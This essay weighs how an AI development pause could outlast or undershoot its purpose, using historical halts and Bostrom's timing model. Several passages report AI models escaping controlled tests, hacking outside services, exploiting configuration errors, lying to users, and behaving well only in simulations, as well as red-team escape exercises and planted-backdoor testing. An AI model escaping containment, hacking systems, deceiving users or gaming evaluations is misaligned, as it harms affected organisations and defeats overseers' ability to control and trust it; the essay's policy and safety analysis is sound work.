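In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan, Angela Merkel's government in Germany announced a three-month moratorium that suspended the previous year's extension of reactor lifetimes and took the seven oldest reactors offline for safety checks. That summer, parliament voted to phase out nuclear power by 2022. None of the seven reactors restarted, and the country's last plants closed on 15 April 2023, according to MIT Climate's *Inside Germany’s power struggle over nuclear energy* (2023).

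Germany's nuclear moratorium after Fukushima is a less clear case of a temporary halt becoming permanent than it looks. AI Impacts notes that no new German reactor had begun construction since 1982, and that a government of Social Democrats and Greens had already decided on a slow phase-out before Merkel came to power and reversed it. In RCC Perspectives, the historian Frank Uekoetter describes the response to Fukushima as part of a "long farewell" to nuclear power. The moratorium itself lasted only as long as the government had promised, and it was a new law, supported by most of the parties in parliament, that made the shutdown permanent.

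The three-month halt may still have made that law easier to pass. With seven reactors already off, a politician who wanted them back would have had to order the restart and take the blame for any accident. So the German case gives some support to the fear that temporary halts will become permanent, but much less than it would if nuclear power had been popular before 2011.

The decision was also expensive. AI Impacts cites estimates that closing half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion a year to Germany. These figures are relevant to whether the phase-out was wise, but German voters had known about the risks of nuclear power for decades, and many weighed them differently.

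With these three, there are eight halts to compare. Five ended within about five years, and the other three have lasted at least 23 years. If that pattern held more widely, the first few years would matter most, because a halt still in place after the people who imposed it had stopped paying attention would tend to stay. But eight cases that writers picked for their interest can't establish that the pattern holds more widely.

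### What a fair sample would need

The AI Impacts studies can't show how often halts end either. AI Impacts looks for cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then picks a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to learn how people come to give up a valuable technology, but it only covers technologies that somebody resisted. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases, geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials, and gives the resistance to all three as continuing to the present.

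Those cases also involved obstacles other than the halts. AI Impacts' main doubt about its own evidence is whether any company or government could have captured enough of the benefit to make the work worth pursuing. For instance, Pfizer had little reason to fight for challenge trials if it stood to gain little from having a vaccine two months earlier. Companies could likewise capture little of the benefit from LSD once Sandoz's patent had expired.

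Some halts may also be forgotten because they succeeded so completely that no one now thinks of them as halts. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a technology, because technologies that were never built get little attention. He mentions Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, and counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned. A list drawn from memory will miss such complete successes as well as the very short halts, and there is no reason to expect these two opposite errors to cancel out.

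A fair sample would include every halt that began in a few chosen countries during a set period, such as 1960 to 2010, however long it lasted. A researcher could search official journals for orders and laws that stopped a whole class of research or use. Voluntary moratoriums would be harder to find, since some exist only as a letter in a scientific journal. For each halt, the researcher would record the reason for it, the condition for ending it and who could lift it, as they stood when it began.

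Of the eight halts above, the five that ended lasted a little under two years on average. That average would be far too short as a forecast for a new halt, because it leaves out the three that continue. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it.

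A researcher would need to know more than how long each halt lasted, because some halts ought to last. Countries have restricted chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, since the 1980s, and the case for restricting them has grown stronger. Specialists would have to judge when, if ever, evidence resolved the concern behind each halt, preferably without knowing when the halt ended. The researcher would also need to compare the halted technologies with similar ones that nobody halted.

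Testing whether deadlines help end halts would require a fairly large sample. If 60% of halts without a deadline outlast the reasons for them, compared with 30% of those with one, a study would need about 40 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI Impacts' list of resisted technologies has only 14 entries, and a few of them, such as airships and dietary restrictions, are hardly halts.

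## Could an AI pause outlast its reason?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite AI pause, by which he meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, and the estimate also covers pauses that last a long time for good reason. His account of how a pause could become indefinite is more useful.

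### Three routes to an indefinite pause

Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. Or they could begin with a temporary pause and keep extending it. Barnett's example is Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, although a separate law closed the plants for good. Regulation could also become so strict that it amounts to a ban. His example of this is American nuclear power, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

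Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He doubts that companies required to prove safety before releasing anything could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

This is the best argument for worrying that a pause would last too long, but it depends on what is required to end the pause. The 1997 hold on pig-cell trials was short partly because the FDA asked for tests and safeguards rather than proof of safety. A government could likewise ask AI companies for specific safeguards and test results.

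Such tests might not be very informative, however. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 10% risk would pass five such tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time, so five passes barely help to tell the two apart. A system with an 80% risk would pass all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. Regulators could therefore rule out the most dangerous systems fairly quickly but still spend years arguing about the rest.

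### Postponement

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later when it would help. Or a brief moratorium might turn into a "permaban", perhaps without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

He suggests two reasons why officials might keep postponing the end of a pause. One is that people give far more weight to immediate drawbacks than to later ones. Someone who means to go swimming but can't face the cold water behaves as if the future lost roughly half its value every minute. Officials due to launch a dangerous technology may feel the same reluctance and postpone the launch each time a new date arrives.

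A pause could also continue indefinitely without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they may prefer to wait another few decades, and by then a new group with the same interests will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

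The risk of a pause lasting too long depends partly on who imposes it. Bostrom sees the least risk when the leading developer stops on its own, because that pause expires once a competitor catches up, and he puts the current lead at a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it grew out of a popular movement that had stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. A strictly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

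The medical cases fit this ranking fairly well. One agency let the pig trials resume within months, while the UN treaty on psychedelics has been in force for fifty years. A worldwide halt also makes a mistake harder to notice, because no country is left to carry on the research and show the others what they are missing.

### How long would be too long?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may come along, but the patient may die first. His model of this choice counts only people alive today and estimates how many more years they can expect to live.

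In the model, people die at a rate of one in 40 a year before superintelligence, which gives them 40 more years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine improves so much that the rate falls to one in 1,400. If it fails, everyone dies. Suppose the risk of failure is 50% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth of its current level each year, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. With a launch after *t* years, the expected number of remaining life-years is

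E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9^t)

The first part is the time people live while they wait. In the second, e^(−t/40) is the share of people still alive at the launch, and the last bracket is the chance that the launch succeeds.

| Delay before launch | Risk at launch | Expected life-years per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
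| 19 years | 7% | 827 |
| 28 years | 3% | 697 |
| 56 years, the age of Schedule I | 0.1% | 375 |
| Forever | None | 40 |

The best delay, t, is where the slope of E is zero, which gives t = ln[0.5 × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and r = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, the best delay is 9.4 years, which matches the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. At that point, another year of waiting would lower the risk by just under two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and the two effects cancel out. A delay of more than almost 28 years is worse than no delay.

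In this model, a pause that runs moderately too long does surprisingly little harm. Launching nearly ten years too late loses 83 expected life-years, compared with 210 for launching immediately, which is about nine years too early. The loss from delay becomes severe only when a pause lasts as long as the restrictions on psychedelics have.

Repeating the model's calculation later wouldn't by itself postpone the launch. After a year, with the risk down to 45%, the best remaining delay would be 8.4 years, so the launch date would stay the same. The date would slip only if people procrastinated or changed their estimate of the risk.

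The best delay depends heavily on that estimate. If the risk starts at 20% and everything else stays the same, the best delay is eight months, which gains less than one life-year per person, and any pause longer than about 16 months is worse than none. If the risk starts at 80%, the best delay is nearly 14 years, and only a pause longer than about 69 years is worse than none. Two people who agree on the rest of the model could therefore disagree about whether a twenty-year pause is better than none.

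The best delay also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. With an initial risk of 50%, if research halves the risk each year, the best delay falls to 3.9 years because the work is soon done. But if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, the best choice is not to wait, because too many people would die during the wait for too little progress.

In his more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In most of these versions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years and comes shortly before the system goes into wide use. A pause imposed long before that would improve safety less per year, but it might be easier to agree on because companies and governments would have less to lose by stopping.

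### What the model leaves out

The most serious objection is that the model counts only people alive today. Human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the model does not count this as a loss. One commenter on the paper points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another observes that people alive now want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting life-years leaves out both wishes.

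Bostrom replies that he doesn't hold this view all things considered and that he wanted to see what follows from one part of a complicated question. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but not of using the 28-year limit as policy. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely.

The result also depends on superintelligence more or less ending ageing. Suppose instead that success gave people only 20 extra years, raising their average remaining life from 40 years to 60. With the other inputs unchanged, the best delay would be about 19.5 years. Even a permanent ban would be better than launching today, because people would live another 40 years on average under a ban, while a 50% chance of 60 years averages only 30.

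Smaller changes to the assumptions shift the best delay by only a few years. If people value future years 3% less for each year of waiting, the best delay in the main example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. So under the model, someone has strong reason to fear a pause of several decades only if they expect enormous benefits, put the risk at about 50% or less, and give little weight to people not yet born.

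### Why a pause might collapse early

Competition could end a pause long before the reason for it disappeared. Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which most governments would like to get rid of but which survive because a country gains by undercutting the others. A country that developed advanced AI while the rest held back might gain much more than a tax haven does. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains a copy can run it, whereas producing a pig free of dangerous viruses takes a special farm and years of breeding.

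A pause would become harder to enforce every year as the cost of training fell. By the estimates Barnett used, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and better methods halved the computation needed for a given result in image recognition about every nine months. If both trends continued during a pause, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost $1 million within six years, and a rule that applied only to giant data centres would no longer cover it.

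Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, because it would otherwise fail as soon as enough people had the means to ignore it. He accepts that this can be read either as a reason to think a long pause is impossible or as a warning about what one would require.

I give his argument about a police state less weight than he does for a pause of ten or twenty years. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could apply controls there. AI also gets cheaper partly because companies spend heavily on research, and much of that money would go elsewhere during a pause. But his argument becomes more convincing the longer the pause lasts, because governments would have to track ever smaller computers.

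### Progress stored up during a pause

The overhang argument, that progress would build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ended, is based on the same falling costs. On the trends above, five years of cheaper chips and better methods would let a company get about 400 times as much out of the same budget, while a two-week pause would let it get about 5% more.

Barnett also sees this as a reason a pause might never end. Officials would see the jump coming and hesitate to allow it, and it would grow larger the longer they hesitated. Neither medical halt had this problem. For example, ending the pig-cell hold a year late would not have made the first transplant more dangerous.

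There is little historical evidence for a large overhang, though. Among several hundred data series on past technologies, the closest match is the land speed record. It stood still from 1939 to 1947, made little progress until 1963, and then rose very quickly for two years as drivers began using jet engines, which engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. Record-breaking cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without them. But AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and chipmakers would have less reason to improve their products if those customers stopped growing.

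A factor of 400 is therefore probably much too high for a worldwide pause that also covered research. It is more plausible for a narrow pause that stopped only the largest training runs while chip production and small experiments continued.

### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by first stopping its frontier models from taking part in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then deciding case by case which runs could resume.

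For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and services OpenAI had misconfigured. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

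On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

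| Company and start | What stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research runs with code execution or internet tools | Some runs resumed quickly; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
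| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of frontier models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Still delayed, until January at the earliest |

These pauses show that a company can stop, fix specific problems and start again, much as the pig-cell companies did in 1998. They show much less about how a government pause would end, because OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming, did the work, judged the result and had strong commercial reasons to resume. The September escape came less than a month after the largest run restarted, so the repairs made over the summer were evidently incomplete.

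Outside checks were limited too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Commercial pressure also affects how long companies are willing to wait. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei calling a general stop or pause in AI development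 "both infeasible and undesirable". For voluntary pauses, at least, ending too soon looks like a larger danger than lasting too long.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Halting drug research delays its benefits. Lifting the halt too early usually harms a limited number of people before someone can step in again, as happened in Diacrin's stroke trial. But an AI system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to order a second halt. If a mistake could be permanent, it makes sense to ask for more evidence before resuming, even if that makes an overlong pause more likely.

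The pig virus is a closer comparison to AI than LSD is, because it might have spread beyond the patients, but even in that case doctors had ways to monitor it and possibly treat it.

But AI work can resume in steps, some of which can be reversed. OpenAI restarted training in August and stopped again in September. A company can train a model without releasing it, or release it without letting it work unsupervised. The argument from irreversibility applies fully only to the steps that people could not undo, and people disagree about which those are. Some researchers would include training, since a capable model might escape before anyone released it.

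Money makes an overlong AI pause less likely than the medical cases suggest. Hardly any company wanted to pursue LSD or primate organs, whereas Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. If a government paused AI, companies would immediately ask to resume, and they could afford good lawyers. That pressure might weaken after a decade, once investors had put their money elsewhere and engineers had found other work.

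Delaying AI could also do far more harm. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from all causes. If advanced AI could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each year of unnecessary delay would mean about 620,000 preventable deaths, a much greater loss than the one estimated for psilocybin. Nobody knows whether AI would save that many people, but the possibility is a good reason to consider when a pause should end as well as whether it should start.

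Researchers could learn a lot during an AI pause by studying existing models, as virologists did by studying patients who had already received pig cells. But if Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest with a finished system, a pause that prevented anyone from building one would also slow the research needed to end the pause. Psychedelic researchers made a similar complaint, that Schedule I restrictions slowed the research needed to lift them.

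### A long pause need not be an overlong one

Many advocates of a pause accept that it could last too long. In a 2023 interview, Bostrom said he had begun to worry that fear of AI might lead to a permanent ban, though he still thought this unlikely. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Bensinger agreed that the risk of doing too much was real but thought the risk of doing too little was far greater. He had earlier written that the institute's leaders would regard never building advanced AI as an unacceptable catastrophe.

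The disagreement is mostly about how long the reason for a pause would last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban, propose a treaty with no end date. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest first creating genetically enhanced people who could help make it safe. Those people would have to be born, grow up and learn the field, which could hardly take less than 25 years, so a 30-year pause would be about as long as the plan requires.

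Some long halts remain justified. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty five years later, and few people argue that it has outlived its purpose. Even in Bostrom's model, which leaves out future generations, the best delay can be very long. It is about 76 years with an initial risk of 80%, safety progress of 1% a year and a 3% discount on future years.

Progress this slow would be almost impossible to distinguish from no progress. Each year, supporters of the pause could say that the danger remained and opponents could say that it had never existed, but neither side would have much new evidence.

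In 2023 Barnett thought the case for an AI catastrophe was too abstract to justify an indefinite pause, and he was somewhat reassured by how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand ordinary morality. The record since then is less reassuring, since by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This strengthens the case for caution, though it falls well short of showing that AI will destroy humanity. If governments had stopped AI development in 2023, those agents would not have existed, and people would still be basing their arguments on GPT-4.

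## How could a pause be written so that it ends when it should?

The wording of a pause determines who has to act before it ends and what happens if nobody does. A Schedule I listing stays in force if officials do nothing, while a rule with an expiry date lapses. Either default will sometimes be wrong, so it is more useful to require somebody to examine the evidence before the default takes effect.

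### An expiry date

If Congress had given LSD's 1970 listing a five-year term, it would have had to decide whether to renew it in October 1975. By then the claim that LSD broke chromosomes had lost most of its support, but the alcoholism trials looked disappointing, federal money had stopped, and no company wanted the drug. Congress would almost certainly have renewed the listing. A review in 1990 might have gone better, because Rick Strassman had just found out how poorly prepared officials were to handle an application. A hearing could have produced simpler rules and saved the next few researchers about a year each, though it would not have paid for their trials.

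If the listing of psychedelics had expired, the penalties for dealing would have ended too, because the same listing covered street dealers and university laboratories. Congress could have avoided this by setting an expiry date only for the extra rules on researchers. An AI law could similarly set an expiry date for a ban on large training runs but not for a duty to report escapes by AI systems.

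An expiry date would have changed little in xenotransplantation. The 1997 hold ended for the first trials after about three months, sooner than any likely expiry date. If the 1999 guidance on primates had been set to expire after five years, it would have ended in 2004, the year the government's advisers recommended against using primates at all.

The opposite danger is that a fixed end date takes no account of what researchers have learned. In Bostrom's model, five years of work lowers a 50% risk of catastrophe to 30% if researchers cut it by a tenth each year, but only to 45% if they cut it by a fiftieth. A five-year pause ends on the same day in both cases. Bostrom argues that a policy of responding to test results can do what no fixed delay can, if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results. Companies could also prepare for a known end date by stockpiling chips.

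A national pause may lose its effect long before its end date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a worldwide halt of five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want a treaty that could last for decades but that leaders could end early. That is reasonable if something makes the leaders reconsider the halt, but nothing required officials to reconsider the restrictions on LSD research, and for a long time hardly any did.

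### A duty to justify each renewal

An expiry date works better if whoever wants a renewal has to give reasons. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended its 1976 halt on recombinant DNA work, but it also had a board of residents review the evidence, and the halt ended within months. Under a similar duty, a health official would have had to publish a view on LSD every few years and say what sort of trial would change it. The FDA would have had to explain how much information about primate viruses was enough.

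Renewal easily becomes a formality. If no applicant is pressing for a change, an official can copy the reasons given last time, and a legislature can renew dozens of rules in one vote. It would help to require officials to state at each renewal what evidence would have led them to end the pause and whether anyone has looked for it.

An AI pause that must be renewed could end while it is still needed. Each renewal vote gives opponents another chance to end it, and AI companies can afford a great deal of lobbying. A deadlocked legislature could also let the pause lapse by accident. One protection is a fallback rule that replaces the ban on large training runs with compulsory inspection of those runs if renewal fails, so that they don't suddenly go unregulated.

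### An exit condition stated as evidence

Psychedelic researchers had a clear target in FDA approval, but the test for showing an accepted medical use without it had at least four versions between 1986 and 2023. A test fixed in the statute would have spared MDMA's supporters much litigation, though they would probably have failed any sensible test because they had no controlled trials.

For primate organs, the FDA could have asked for a colony that stayed free of a list of viruses for three generations. Breeders would then have known what standard to meet. But the agency might have had to accept a trial that its advisers thought too dangerous, since an animal can be free of every virus on the list and still carry one that nobody has discovered.

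The first Maryland heart transplant came close to this failure, because the rules had concentrated on PERV and a different virus became active.

AI makes the problem worse, because a company can train its model on anything that resembles the test, and the model may find shortcuts of its own. According to Scher and colleagues, current models exploit unintended solutions and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which compliance work crowds out work on the real risks. He thinks a rule allowing development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that the standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

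Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping part of the test secret and replacing that part often. They also need the power to add a condition when a new danger appears. To stop them from adding conditions forever, the law could limit that power to dangers serious enough to have justified a pause on their own.

### Permission for the research that would supply the evidence

Schedule I never banned trials, so a clause permitting them would have added little. Researchers lacked the drug and the money. The National Institute of Mental Health took over Sandoz's remaining LSD in 1966 and distributed it to investigators. If a federal agency had kept a stock of several psychedelics after 1976, Strassman might have avoided most of the 18 months he spent looking for DMT. The 1997 hold caused less trouble of this kind because the FDA wanted laboratory tests, which the hold didn't cover.

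The same AI experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, so it is hard to define which research a pause should permit. The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, proposed stopping only the training of models larger than GPT-4, leaving other research and existing products alone. MIRI's much stricter draft would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an international technical body could still authorise special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes and test new models itself.

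The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods. Scher's group argues that a limit on computation would otherwise become ineffective, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run just under the limit five years from now would match one that needs 243 times as much computation today.

Such a narrow permission could prolong the pause by preventing the research needed to end it. Scher's group expects the hardest problems of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) to appear only in systems more advanced than today's. The treaty forbids building those systems, so researchers might work for twenty years without encountering the problems that matter most. Under a broader permission, however, a company could call its next model a safety experiment. Bostrom also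 warns that an exemption for national security would push the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny.

Researchers also have to stay in the field. MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't help build bombs elsewhere. A similar scheme for AI would also keep people available to do safety research.

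### A named body with a deadline

No law sets a deadline for a final decision on a petition to reschedule a drug. Three years after the health department evaluated marijuana, the government still had not decided whether to reschedule most of it. A one-year limit would have forced an answer, though not necessarily a better one. In 1986, for example, the DEA took only six months to reject its own judge's advice on MDMA. A deadline might have helped more with primate organs, because the FDA had left the question to a committee that did not yet exist. A named official with twelve months to report could have answered in 2000 instead of 2004.

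What happens if the regulator misses its deadline matters more than the deadline itself. If the FDA doesn't respond in time, a new drug trial can begin, but a trial already on hold stays stopped. If an AI pause ended whenever the regulator missed its deadline, a company could end it by submitting more documents than the regulator could review in time. But if the pause continued by default, the deadline would have little force. The least bad option seems to be letting a court order the regulator to decide, without the court making the decision itself, though courts are slow too.

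Deadlines can also lead to bad refusals. An official who has to decide quickly and will be blamed for any accident has a strong reason to say no. Officials who refuse should at least have to explain why in writing and say what is missing, as the FDA must when it keeps a trial on hold.

### Resumption in stages

Transplant surgeons already work in stages. In one current trial of pig kidneys, a committee has to review the first six patients before the study can continue. Congress could have created an intermediate class for promising but unproven drugs, which scientists could study under ordinary rules but nobody could sell. LSD researchers in the 1970s would then have needed one federal approval instead of two. This might have attracted a few of the young psychiatrists who never entered the field, but probably not a commercial sponsor.

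American officials tried something similar with AI in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI could at first offer GPT-5.6 only in tiers with limited access, because officials judged it about as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls had made those two models unavailable for several weeks before customers got them back.

Early stages are poor at revealing rare dangers. If a serious failure affects one user in 10,000, a first stage with 1,000 users will miss it about 90% of the time. Each stage is also harder to reverse than the last, since hospitals and banks may depend on the system by then. But a first stage can also become permanent if a regulator limits a model to a few approved customers for years and the company makes enough money from them not to complain.

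### Exit terms in the AI proposals

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the March 2023 letter that people remember as a call for a six-month pause, asked for "at least 6 months" and set no end date. Laboratories and independent experts were to use that time to write safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote supports this phrase with a much weaker standard from the OECD, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Heart surgery, for example, can meet the OECD standard even though it can never be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

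The signatories did not name anyone to decide when the protocols were good enough, and, as Fortune (2023) noted, they did not explain how to verify the pause either. When the six months were up, the organisers issued a press release titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). So even they treated the six-month minimum as an expiry date. The letter did not secure a pause (The Guardian, 2023), but if the laboratories had stopped, they could have cited that headline as a reason to start again, and their critics could have replied that the letter asked for "at least" six months.

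The October 2025 statement has no end date. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One signatory stresses in Asia Times that the statement, unlike the 2023 call, does not ask for a temporary pause. Again, nobody is responsible for declaring that the conditions are met.

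A survey could measure the consensus. Scher's group cites one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If "broad consensus" meant that 90% of researchers put the risk below 10%, the 2023 figure of 62% would fall short. But the result would depend on who was surveyed, and after ten years of prohibition there might be few experts left except those employed to administer it.

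Of these texts, only MIRI's draft has a proper procedure. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement, and the parties would meet every three years to review the treaty. If the head of the technical body changed an important threshold in an emergency, the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This expiry date is sensible but applies only to the official's emergency powers. The halt itself would continue if a review conference ended without agreement, so either country alone could keep it in place.

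The conditions for lifting the pause are also vague. Scher's group suggests a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders could add others, such as a solution to unemployment. These conditions are reasonable, but a government that disliked the idea of superintelligence could always judge that one of them hadn't been met.

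A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but withdrawing does not let it lawfully resume the paused work. Under Article XV of MIRI's earlier version of the treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, a state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips before it leaves, and other countries may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence. The drafters point out that treaties of unlimited duration sometimes collapse anyway. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. An AI treaty could likewise end because two governments had stopped trusting each other, even if the safety problem was no closer to being solved.

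The texts from 2026 are mostly about slowing down. In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier". The blogger thezvi rightly notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for a change of pace now, so an exit condition would have had nothing to end. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that such tools are wanted because a company that stopped alone would lose out to its competitors. If the tools could raise the pace as well as lower it, they might also make it easier to end a slowdown gradually.

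In a September letter, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws asked companies to agree on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They want the companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race for capability. But nobody has a unit for comparing the two. Even if someone did, safety could start low, improve faster than capability for years, and still be inadequate. The companies would presumably judge for themselves whether the condition had been met.

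Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published the same month, proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on pace, and global cooperation. The evaluators could supply evidence for ending a pause, but the company would still decide whether to end it unless it gave them a vote.

### The 1997 conditions, rewritten for AI agents

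The FDA's three requirements for pig-cell trials were more specific than anything in these texts. Suppose a government paused the use of AI agents that can break into computer systems and wanted to lift the pause one developer at a time, on similar terms.

| Requirement in 1997 | Exit condition for AI agents | Can anyone measure it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive and specific test for infectious PERV in pig material before use | A test before release for whether an agent will attack systems it has no permission to enter | Partly |
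| A test to screen patients afterwards, with clinical follow-up | Complete logs, a monitor that detects unauthorised access, and a tested way to shut the agent down | Mostly, on the developer's own computers; not for copies elsewhere |
| Consent forms that explain the risk of infection | Notice to customers and to others whose systems the agent might attack | Notice, yes; consent, no |

Testers can partly measure the first condition by counting attacks in simulations. If an agent completes 1,000 simulated jobs without an attack, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300 attacks a day for an agent that did 100,000 jobs daily. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers would need 3 million jobs without an attack, which is feasible with software but never was with patients. Unlike a virus in a laboratory, however, an agent may recognise a simulation and behave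 well until it is released, so the count strictly applies only to simulations.

Virologists can check a test's sensitivity by adding a known amount of virus to a sample. The nearest equivalent for AI is to train some models to misbehave in secret, mix them with normal ones, and have testers try to find the altered models without knowing which is which. The normal models would show how often the test raises a false alarm. If the testers caught ten out of ten altered models, the test could still miss about a quarter of them in general. They would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show that the test finds at least 95%. Even that result would cover only faults planted on purpose, and nobody knows whether accidental ones are harder to find.

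There was a similar gap in 1997. According to the guideline that the CDC reprinted, studies of existing patients might not predict the risk from future transplant products. For the same reason, each new AI model would probably need its own test.

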